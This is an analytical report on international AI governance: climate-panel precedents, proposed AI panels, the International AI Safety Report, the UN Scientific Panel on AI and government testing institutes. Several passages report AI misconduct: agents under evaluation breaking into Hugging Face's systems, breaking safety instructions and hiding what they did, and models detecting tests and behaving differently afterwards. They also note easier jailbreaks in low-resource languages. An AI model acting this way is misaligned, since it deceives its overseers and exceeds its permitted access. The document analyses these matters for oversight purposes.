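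### Small islands and borrowed scientists

Small island states have few climate scientists of their own, but they have used climate science effectively. In 2008 their alliance began pressing for a warming limit of 1.5°C, when most governments were settling on 2°C. Hare and colleagues founded Climate Analytics in Germany that year. Partly with German government money, its researchers analysed emissions scenarios, briefed island delegates and helped them prepare written arguments.

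Much of the islands' case for a 1.5°C limit rested on public research about rising seas and dying coral, which other delegations could check. A UN expert review concluded in 2015 that 2°C was not a safe limit, and in December that year the Paris Agreement committed countries to pursue efforts to stay within 1.5°C. Governments then asked the IPCC to study that target. Its 2018 report found that warming of 1.5°C would destroy 70–90% of tropical coral reefs, while 2°C would destroy more than 99%. The islands also succeeded because they had skilled diplomats, powerful allies and a strong moral claim, but without the science they would have had trouble explaining why half a degree mattered.

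They have argued in the same way about the timetable. When others called the faster schedule rushed, Saint Kitts and Nevis replied that it was shorter than the previous one because this cycle includes fewer special reports. Climate Analytics' *IPCC input into the second Global Stocktake still on the table* (2025), published within two weeks of a failed session in Lima, set out which reports might miss the stocktake.

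Climate Analytics strongly supports the 1.5°C limit, so it is not neutral. This helped the islands, which needed an expert on their side. The arrangement worked because the climate evidence was public. An island government could hire equally good AI researchers, but they would still have no way to examine an unreleased model.

### Proposals for an AI panel

France and Canada proposed an Intergovernmental Panel on AI in 2018, but the project became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser forum. Some researchers backed the original idea. According to *International AI Institutions*, Kemp and colleagues wanted a panel that would publish a broad assessment every three years and quick studies of urgent questions in between. Interest in a panel returned in 2023, after ChatGPT brought AI to the attention of heads of government.

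The Global AI Observatory was the broadest of the new proposals. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues) proposed that it supply the facts governments would need before they could regulate AI seriously. It would have kept a standard database of AI incidents and a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, judged by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and how much is at stake. It would also have gathered data on spending and uses, and run working groups on jobs, education, media and health care. Its annual report would have included predictions for the next two or three years.

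Mulgan and colleagues said the observatory would have to work much faster than the IPCC. They suggested collecting contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens and rewarding employees who reported wrongdoing. They wanted it to focus on facts more than prescription, but also to offer governments model laws and, ideally, set rules for access to AI models, which would have made it partly a regulator. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues for a business school's website, leaves out the model laws and the access rules.

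The Commission on Frontier AI, which Ho and colleagues described the same month, was narrower. It would have brought experts together to establish a scientific position on what advanced AI might do and how to manage it. Because there was little research on the risks, they suggested that the commission organise conferences, publish research agendas and write a shared conceptual framework, as the biodiversity panel had done. They also wanted a clear separation between the experts and the officials who represent states.

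They acknowledged weaknesses in the proposal. Governments nominate the IPCC's authors, but climate science is a large, established discipline that can resist political pressure, and the study of AI risk was not. Broad representation might also make it harder to reach any meaningful conclusion. They judged the goal worthwhile in most circumstances, but warned that such a commission might fail to build consensus, and that smaller, less formal advisory panels might suit the speed of AI better.

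People from the industry made a similar proposal that October. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the Financial Times for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. With several others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, they proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Scientists rather than diplomats would lead it, and it would regularly report on what AI could do, what risks it posed and what was likely to come. Its backers knew the technology well, but some of them ran or invested in companies whose products the panel would assess. These backers also had reason to prefer a panel that reported on their companies to an agency that could license them.

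In an August 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. They recommended that the UN produce periodic reports with deep involvement from its member states, and that independent scientists write a separate annual assessment of advanced AI. Governments would feel that they owned the UN reports, and the scientists would not have to wait for governments. The arrangement in 2026 roughly follows this plan.

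### The case for informing without powers

All these proposals were for bodies that would mainly inform, and the first argument for this limit is that states are more likely to accept it. A government can join a panel that only writes reports without giving up any policy it cares about. Ho and colleagues observe that consensus may be harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive. Saudi Arabia, which has opposed rapid cuts in the use of oil, takes part in the IPCC but would hardly have joined a body that could order such cuts.

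However, members that give up so little can obstruct the work with little consequence to themselves. Because the IPCC decides by consensus, a few determined governments have kept it from setting a timetable for more than three years. The founders of an AI panel could avoid this by fixing the publication date in its rules and letting the scientists publish without government approval, but a government that disliked a report could then truthfully say it had never agreed to it.

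Advocates also argue that providing information does not infringe on sovereignty, because each state remains free to decide what to do with it. This is legally correct. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists sovereignty among the grounds for withdrawal, along with national interests, security and prosperity. The announcement did not tie any particular ground to the IPCC, but the panel was among the organizations listed, despite having no power over American law.

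Governments have some reason to resist reports even from a body with no power over them, because the findings can put them under pressure. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate convention's secretariat, told Carbon Brief that having the new reports in 2028 would put countries under "much higher pressure" to be ambitious in the stocktake. Advocates want facts to create such pressure, so they cannot also promise that every government will be comfortable with them. An AI panel that found a model unsafe would create difficulties for the government of the model's home country, even if the panel recommended nothing.

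Companies might tell more to a body that cannot punish them, and aviation offers some evidence for this. In 1976 the US aviation regulator handed its system for reporting near misses to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons, and has received more than two million reports. An AI company that discovered its model had deceived testers might likewise be more willing to tell a scientific panel than a regulator.

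But an informing body passes what it learns to governments, and they can punish. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two models after the US government heard about a jailbreak. A company aware of this may be careful about what it tells an international panel, or may share only results that make it look good. Pilots have a strong reason to report unintentional mistakes promptly, because the regulator generally waives penalties for those who do. The waiver motivates them only because the regulator could otherwise penalise them. So the aviation example supports having a separate body to collect reports, but it does not show that such a body works well when nobody has the power to punish.

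Unless companies share their data, an AI panel has much less to work with than the IPCC had, since temperature records and ice cores are open to any scientist. Mulgan and colleagues complained in 2023 that much of the most important work on AI was deliberately secret. *International AI Institutions* cites Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who wanted an IPCC-like panel for information technology with enough leverage to persuade companies to share key data. Without that leverage, a panel could review the published research very well and still miss the most dangerous model in existence.

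The last argument is that governments cannot write sensible rules for something they do not understand, so they need agreed facts first. Climate policy seems to fit this pattern. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in 1987, before scientists had firmly established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. They then tightened the limits as scientific assessments came in. Insisting on agreed facts first can also give a government that wants no rules a respectable way to delay them by asking for more research.

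AI may change too quickly for that sequence anyway. The IPCC chose authors for its current reports in August 2025, and the earliest date under discussion for the first report is April 2028. An AI panel on the same schedule would have chosen its authors eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and in December 2026 it would still be 16 months from publishing. Ho and colleagues cited estimates in 2023 that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, the cost would fall more than 20-fold between the selection of authors and the first report. A finding that only a few rich companies could afford a dangerous model might be correct when drafted but wrong by publication. Annual reports and quick studies would help, but reviewers and governments would have less time to examine them, and the countries with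 the fewest experts would find it hardest to keep up.

Even prompt, accurate reports may not settle much if states disagree about something other than the facts. Goldberg doubts that faster reports would change the "fundamental calculations of interest" behind climate politics. Oil exporters can accept the physics and still want to sell oil. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than when the IPCC first reported, though nobody knows how much higher they would be without its work. Likewise, the United States and China could agree on exactly what a new AI model can do, and each could still conclude that it must have the model first.

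Agreed facts probably matter more to governments that do not yet know where their interests lie. The island states could campaign for a 1.5°C limit on warming because they knew what 2°C would do to them. Most finance ministries have no comparable estimate of what an AI model like Mythos could do to their banks.

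## The International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel on AI

The International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel on AI both review existing research on AI, and both avoid recommending policies. The Safety Report grew out of a British summit in 2023 and has appeared in two full editions. The UN Panel published its first findings in July 2026. Governments do not approve the text of either, although they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

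### The Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments attending agreed to support a shared review of the science, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, the work of 96 experts, came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris.

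The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the Delhi summit. More than 100 experts worked on it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They included an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries.

These advisers comment on drafts but have no veto, and the writers decide what goes in. The drawback is that no government has accepted the findings, since countries that back the report have only nominated advisers.

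Britain appears to pay most of the cost. Its government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The AI Security Institute also tests frontier models and publishes the results, so it helps assess a field in which it takes part.

The United States nominated an adviser for the first edition but did not back the second, as Bengio confirmed. China backed the second edition. The report lost little evidence because of the American decision, since papers by American universities and companies remain public. But one purpose of a shared assessment is to give the two governments the same starting point, which is harder when only one of them backs it.

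Because a yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly, the International AI Safety Report added short "Key Updates" in late 2025. The first, in October, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, in November, covered safeguards and companies' safety frameworks. The February 2026 edition concluded that evidence for several risks had grown substantially and that methods for managing them were improving but insufficient. It gave a good account of how AI was changing cyberattacks, but it did not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later.

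### What resolution 79/325 created

The UN Panel gets its authority from the General Assembly, where every country has one vote. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology, governments promised to create the Panel. They did so on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the Panel to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel may add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary.

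The resolution limits the Panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and to the non-military domain. The second limit is awkward because the same model could help a criminal hack a bank or an army hack a power grid. The Panel has concluded that it must also leave out military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends a list, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel's *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries, or more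 than 65 for every seat. The Secretary-General chose 19 women and 21 men.

The UN General Assembly voted on the appointments on 12 February 2026. 117 countries voted in favour, two voted against and two abstained, according to Danish (2026) in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, a paper for an organisation of developing countries. The other 72 UN members did not vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, although the appointees included two American scientists. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the initiative but worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

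The resolution requires every candidate to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and to keep doing so after appointment. It does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, or say who should review them or when a conflict of interest requires a member to step aside. The Panel's money comes from the UN's existing resources and from voluntary contributions, which donors and the UN are supposed to make public. The General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the arrangement continues.

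### The preliminary report

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They had about three months to write a report in time for a UN conference in July. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They called the report preliminary and promised a full one for 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but few countries build it. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Companies made 91% of all these models.

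Computing power is concentrated too. The United States had 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. UN News (2026) added these to give the two countries roughly 90%, which became one of the report's best-known figures. The figure covers only clusters that researchers know about, and it counts them by location rather than by who controls them, so an American company's data centre in Norway would count as Norwegian. Having a large share of the world's chips in a country also doesn't mean that its government may use them.

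The passages on testing are the most useful for a state with few experts. Developers design most of the methods for evaluating their own models, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel concluded that without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, confidence in safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Some developers now hold back models that exceed a risk threshold, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but they set the thresholds themselves and no outsider checks them. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

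The Panel covered some matters that rarely come up in debates about frontier models, such as translation errors in Tigrinya, which has seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Researchers found that machine translation into or out of Tigrinya had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Eritrea's health minister may need to know about such errors more urgently than how a model scores in mathematics.

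The members also listed questions they could not answer, including whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, but Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel also could not say whether savings on individual tasks would add up to growth across an economy, or how far AI had raised the risk of an engineered pandemic. It counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but found little evidence on which of them work.

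The Panel described the general problem as an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it is good enough, it may be too late. The dilemma is real, but recognizing it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. That depends on how bad the consequences of a mistake would be, a judgment the Panel's mandate leaves to politicians. The members named financial markets only as a possible subject for a later brief.

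### Two thematic briefs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. An agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out a task by itself. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this accident the subject of its first brief, which it released on 21 September as heads of government gathered in New York. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief.

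Bengio explained there that researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that let it do so. All three conditions were present that summer. The Panel offered two readings of the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, a problem with known remedies. The more worrying possibility is that current training methods lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Such agents might defeat any safeguards they can understand and plan around.

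Two months is fast for an international body. The members were careful not to predict a severe loss of control, but they were less careful in their press release, where they declared that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a lot to conclude from one incident, even with the wider research that the brief reviews. The Panel could use only existing research under its mandate and had no right to see the agents' records, so the brief could be no better than what OpenAI and outside investigators had already made public.

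The second brief, in November, covered how countries can build their own AI capacity. A country can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build its own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The Panel thought that most of the benefit depends on data, skills and institutions. Data can serve many projects, yet it attracts the least investment. A government can adapt an open model to a local language at modest cost, using rented computing power and carefully chosen local text.

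The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network (UNIN), explains that users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text than in English. A government can check this by having native speakers write test questions. It does not need an unreleased model or a developer's permission, and a small university could do the work.

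China had urged the Panel in February to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and many developing countries want the same. Nothing suggests that the members chose the subject under pressure. But Chinese state media outlet Xinhua also reports the Panel as concluding that countries taking these routes can "sidestep many AI risks". They can avoid some risks of using a frontier model, such as depending on a supplier who may cut off access, but they are still exposed to attacks by others who use one. For example, someone could use Mythos to attack a bank in Accra even if Ghana never builds or buys a similar model.

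### How a finding reaches a minister

Both assessments have reported that some AI models can recognise when someone is testing them. A model might then behave well in the test and differently afterwards, so a government should be wary of a good score. The finding has to go through several people before it reaches a minister.

| Step | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Researchers publish a study | Researchers publish a study |
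| Drafting | Bengio's writing team selects and summarises it | Some of the 40 members do so, with help from UN University staff |
| Comments | Advisers from 29 countries and three organisations, and other reviewers | The other members, and outside experts if the Panel consults them |
| Final decision | The writers | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| Presentation | AI summits | General Assembly briefings and the Global Dialogue |
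| Last link | The adviser, or an official who reads the report | Diplomats, or an official who reads the report |

How much a government learns from the Safety Report depends largely on its adviser. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, and the Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents the findings to the public. An Australian minister who doubts the claim about tests can ask Zhu, who saw the drafts and knows the field. About 160 UN members have no adviser. Their ministers can download the same report, but someone in the ministry has to notice it and understand it.

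The UN Panel reaches every country, though mostly through diplomats. Its co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (UN Transcripts, 2026) records their briefing on 19 June 2026. The main occasion for presenting the Panel's work is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, alongside an AI conference run by the UN's telecommunications agency. At the Dialogue, the Panel presented its report to governments, companies and researchers.

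The Dialogue does not make rules. Its co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary that no government has to sign. The meeting lasts only two days, and if each of the UN's 193 members spoke for five minutes, the speeches alone would take 16 hours. Afterward, a diplomat sends a report to the foreign ministry, which may pass it to the technology ministry, which may pass it to the finance ministry. The warning about test scores could easily be left out at any of these steps.

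Secretary-General António Guterres said in February that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would let all countries take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technical capacity (Euronews, 2026). The Panel has made a start on this, but its work is not equally accessible in all six official UN languages. Its *Preliminary Report* criticises AI companies for neglecting most of the world's languages, yet the report's page offers only the executive summary in all six, and the full text only in English and French. An official in Lima or Amman who wants the evidence behind the summary has to read it in a foreign language.

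Neither body can find out whether a particular new model behaves differently when it is being tested. No treaty or law obliges companies to answer questions for the Safety Report. The UN Panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, but the resolution gives it no right to demand data, question developers or examine unreleased models. The Panel's members note that one promising method for detecting dishonesty reads a model's internal activity, and that outsiders can check it on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access.

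A member of either group could ask a company for help as a favour. The company might agree, but it would decide what to show. Neither body could have told a government which algorithms to worry about because of the weaknesses in encryption that the NSA announced in December 2026.

### Procedures and company employees

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that developing countries wanted a channel through which governments could give the Panel administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any such influence. The governments could not agree, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the Panel should choose evidence, review drafts or settle disagreements.

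In the climate and biodiversity panels, governments decide such rules together. At the UN Panel, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write and apply the rules themselves. Oweke concedes that this gives the Panel great freedom, but most of its members do not know the UN well, and they had to invent a procedure while writing their first report. He also notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

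He also pointed out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, some of which face accusations of suppressing their own staff's unfavourable research. The rule on nationality does not prevent this, because the four company employees are not American. The Panel's two American members are university professors. The limit of two members per employer would, in theory, allow 20 companies to fill every seat.

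Excluding company scientists would deprive the Panel of knowledge about frontier models that professors lack, and the four on the 40-member Panel cannot outvote the others. The Panel replies that members must disclose their interests, and that each has promised, as a UN expert on mission, not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise covers orders from an employer, but it does less to address a member who sincerely shares the views of most colleagues at the company, or who hopes to keep working there.

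A group at Umeå University in Sweden went further a week after the preliminary report came out. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) stressed that they had no evidence of improper influence, but objected that outsiders could not check for it because the Panel had not published members' declarations of interest. They also said the Panel had played down disagreement, although its task is to document disagreement as well as consensus. The disclaimer mentions only that no member has to endorse every point.

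Their strongest point is that the Panel criticises a system in which developers assess their own models, but its own claims about what AI can do rest heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them. The Panel does not explain how it corrected for this. Publishing the correction would be an easy improvement. The Panel could label each figure with its source so that readers can see whether a company tested its own product.

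Tucker and colleagues also wondered whether governments could filter the Panel's findings. The Panel has since said in its September press release that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. The staff who help with drafting belong administratively to the UN University but answer to the Panel on content. Publishing declarations of interest would be a bigger step than critics sometimes imply. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, but at the IPCC a committee reviews them in confidence.

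### The donors

The preliminary report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as having given money or help in kind, but omits the amounts and conditions. Tucker and colleagues found it awkward that three rich governments and a fund built on a technology fortune should support a body that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries and firms. Virginia Dignum, one of Tucker's co-authors, sat on the UN advisory group that recommended the Panel, and the magazine that published their article has received Omidyar grants.

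In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The article is headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*. One donor, the Omidyar Network, announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet.

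A tie of this kind gives a reason for bias but does not show that bias occurred. The Panel's first brief was severe about OpenAI, so it hardly looks like a favour to the industry, though an investor in Anthropic might welcome criticism of Anthropic's main rival. Outsiders cannot tell whether this affected the choice of subject, because there is no public record of how the Panel made it. The subject was also the most obvious one, since few AI accidents have been as serious.

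The resolution gave the Panel a yearly deadline but no budget of its own, so the UN had to look for donors, and those most interested in AI often have a stake in it. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling contributions so that no donor pays for a particular piece of work. Regular UN funding would reduce donors' influence further, but members would have to agree to it, and the United States is the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget.

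### A definition without designers

The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio objects to how the Panel defines AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works toward "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some degree of autonomy. In 2023 it dropped both phrases and referred to "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 brought back the word "designed". The UN Panel describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or anyone who sets them.

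Salvaggio argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) that this wording makes autonomy look like a natural property of the machine instead of a decision by its makers. He fears that laws will copy the definition and that companies will escape blame more easily. He attributes the wording partly to Bengio, whose warnings about AI that acts against its designers' wishes draw attention to the system and away from the firm.

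The Panel has a partial defence in its own text. It finds that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm, a sentence Salvaggio himself approves of. It also says that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release. There is also a scientific reason to drop "human-defined", because the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have pursued something nobody at OpenAI had asked for. But people designed and trained those agents, so the Panel could accurately have kept the word "designed". Since the OECD's wording made its way into European law, it would be worth restoring that word in the 2027 report.

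### The American objections

The US government objects to the UN Panel's existence more than to anything it has found. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said the UN should not dictate AI governance.

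The Panel cannot dictate anything, and the resolution forbids it even to prescribe. But the worry that its assessments will lead to governance has some basis. The Panel's report goes straight to the Dialogue, and in 2027 the Dialogue's co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Presenting the report in July, Guterres warned that people and governments would lose influence if AI advanced without shared rules. He told governments "do not wait," according to UN Transcripts. He was speaking for himself, not for the scientists, though many listeners would not have noticed the difference.

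The Panel has also occasionally blurred the line between assessment and recommendation. Its report calls a UN platform "one promising option" for talks between developers and governments, and suggests that a fund proposed by Guterres may help poorer countries. Both ideas may be good, but they are mild recommendations in favour of the institution that created the Panel, and American officials can quote them against the Panel. An article in Tech Policy Press makes the related argument that questions such as how a state should attract private investment in AI are political however scientifically one approaches them.

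The United States also declined to back the second Safety Report, which has no formal connection with the Dialogue, so fear of the UN cannot explain that decision. Both assessments now lack the support of the government best placed to help them get information from inside American companies.

### Whether the two efforts duplicate each other

Bengio's double role is useful because he is among the most cited scientists in the world and can keep the two groups from contradicting each other by accident. But it also means that the two reports are not independent checks. Both groups read much the same research, and the phrase "evidence dilemma" appeared in the first Safety Report about a year and a half before the UN Panel used it. A minister who finds the same warning in both reports may think that two bodies have confirmed it, when both may have relied on the same few studies and the same people's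 judgement. If Bengio is mistaken about how likely people are to lose control of AI, both reports may be biased in the same direction.

Having Ressa as co-chair and 38 other members reduces this danger at the UN. Even so, Tucker and colleagues thought that the preliminary report focused too much on frontier AI and catastrophic risk relative to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this reflected the research interests of the panel's most prominent members. The November brief shifted the balance somewhat toward everyday harms.

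The UN Panel answers the charge that it duplicates the Safety Report by contrasting its continuing work with "one-off reports". This answer is weak, because the Safety Report has appeared in two editions with two updates between them. The Panel's broader scope is a better answer. The Safety Report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them, in enough detail for a specialist. The UN Panel also covers benefits, jobs, children, languages and human rights, and it represents many countries that have no adviser on the Safety Report.

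Pouget, Dennis and colleagues had proposed a similar division, but with governments deeply involved in the UN's reports. Governments instead stayed out of the text, so both assessments are by independent scientists and no state has accepted either. The two could still specialise more than they do. The Safety Report could cover the technical evidence on frontier models, and the UN Panel could openly cite that work instead of reassessing the evidence. The Panel's 40 members could then spend their time on what the evidence means in places that researchers seldom study.

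The General Assembly can decide whether the Panel should continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027. The Safety Report has no founding treaty or expiry date, and will continue as long as Britain and enough other governments support it.

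## The network of government AI testing institutes

The Safety Report and the UN Panel both rely on other people's published work. Government testing institutes run their own experiments, and those in Britain and the United States can often do so before a model is released. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members compare how they test AI. The network publishes guidance and has run three joint exercises. It cannot require companies to hand over models or members to share their findings with each other.

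### Members and mandate

The network grew out of the Seoul Statement, which governments signed at an AI summit in May 2024. Germany and Italy signed it and could have become members. But that September the US government announced that Kenya would be the last member for now, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Experts from the members first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

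The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it took its present name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes that year. The new name suits the group's work, which is mostly about how to measure AI well.

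Members have promised to share research, their own evaluation results, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools, but only "as appropriate". This phrase, which Lara Thurnherr (2025) quotes from the founding meeting in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, leaves each member free to withhold whatever it likes. Methods are easier to share than findings, and in 2026 the members completed their first guidance document, which explains how to choose a test, keep results comparable and draw out a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as support for the growing number of outside evaluators.

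### How two members see unreleased models

In 2023, three leading AI companies promised the British government early access to their models. That week, Mulani and Whittlestone argued in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that access alone might not give officials enough warning. They wanted companies to report voluntarily on their tests and computing power before, during and after training. Only a few trusted officials would see the full reports, because a leak could help competitors or criminals. Mulani and Whittlestone also worried that companies might avoid tests likely to reveal risks, and suggested assurances about how the government would use the results.

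The British institute still relied on developers to give it access voluntarily. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, eight developers agreed to let it test their products before launch, but it then had trouble getting access to the systems, according to the Canadian news site The Logic.

The US institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Specialists from other parts of the US government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

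These terms make the tests better but the results harder to share. A classified test excludes anyone without a security clearance, which normally rules out foreign officials. Lending out a model without safeguards is dangerous. Companies also expect the institutes to protect their trade secrets, and Thurnherr points out that if a company loses trust in an institute, it may withhold information unless the law compels it to cooperate. The Americans therefore have several good reasons not to tell an official in Nairobi what they found. Britain is better placed because it has a separate deal with the United States to share information and develop evaluations together.

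The institutes' budgets differ widely. The US institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. That puts the British budget at around $80 million a year. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Canada set up its own institute in 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, or roughly seven million US dollars a year. The Canadian government is now investing another 50 million Canadian dollars to expand it, according to *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, an announcement by the country's innovation ministry, ISED.

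Canada started with a budget not far below the American one, but most frontier developers are in the United States. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* mentions an agreement on research and testing with Cohere, a Canadian developer. Kenya has no frontier developer and few testers. The list of contributors to the network's largest exercise appears to include four people from Kenya and about a dozen from Singapore.

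### The American institute stops publishing

The US institute published reports that other governments could read, but in June 2026 the Trump administration told it to pause them while officials carried out the president's new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but a month later it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

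The institute also hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department, the institute's parent, had made the change necessary, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

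Some critics fear the White House will soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Even if they are right, foreign governments lose information when a well-informed institute reports only to its own leaders. A member that cannot test unreleased models itself now depends more on Britain, which has continued to publish, including on Mythos.

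### What Thurnherr would share

Thurnherr's paper examines what information Britain and the United States should share with the rest of the network. Sharing could help members agree on standards, trust each other and avoid repeating work. To weigh these benefits against the risks, she sorts information into three groups, based on whether it includes a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security.

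| Recommendation | Information | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluating models and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | A leak would do little harm, and other institutes could start work sooner |
| Decide case by case | Early research, forecasts of capabilities and risks, detailed test methods, evaluation results once a model is public | Useful to other members, but some details could help misuse or damage relations with developers |
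| Withhold from the network, though perhaps share with a trusted ally | Results before a model's release, access to unreleased models, trade secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | A leak could help rivals or thieves, and companies might stop cooperating |

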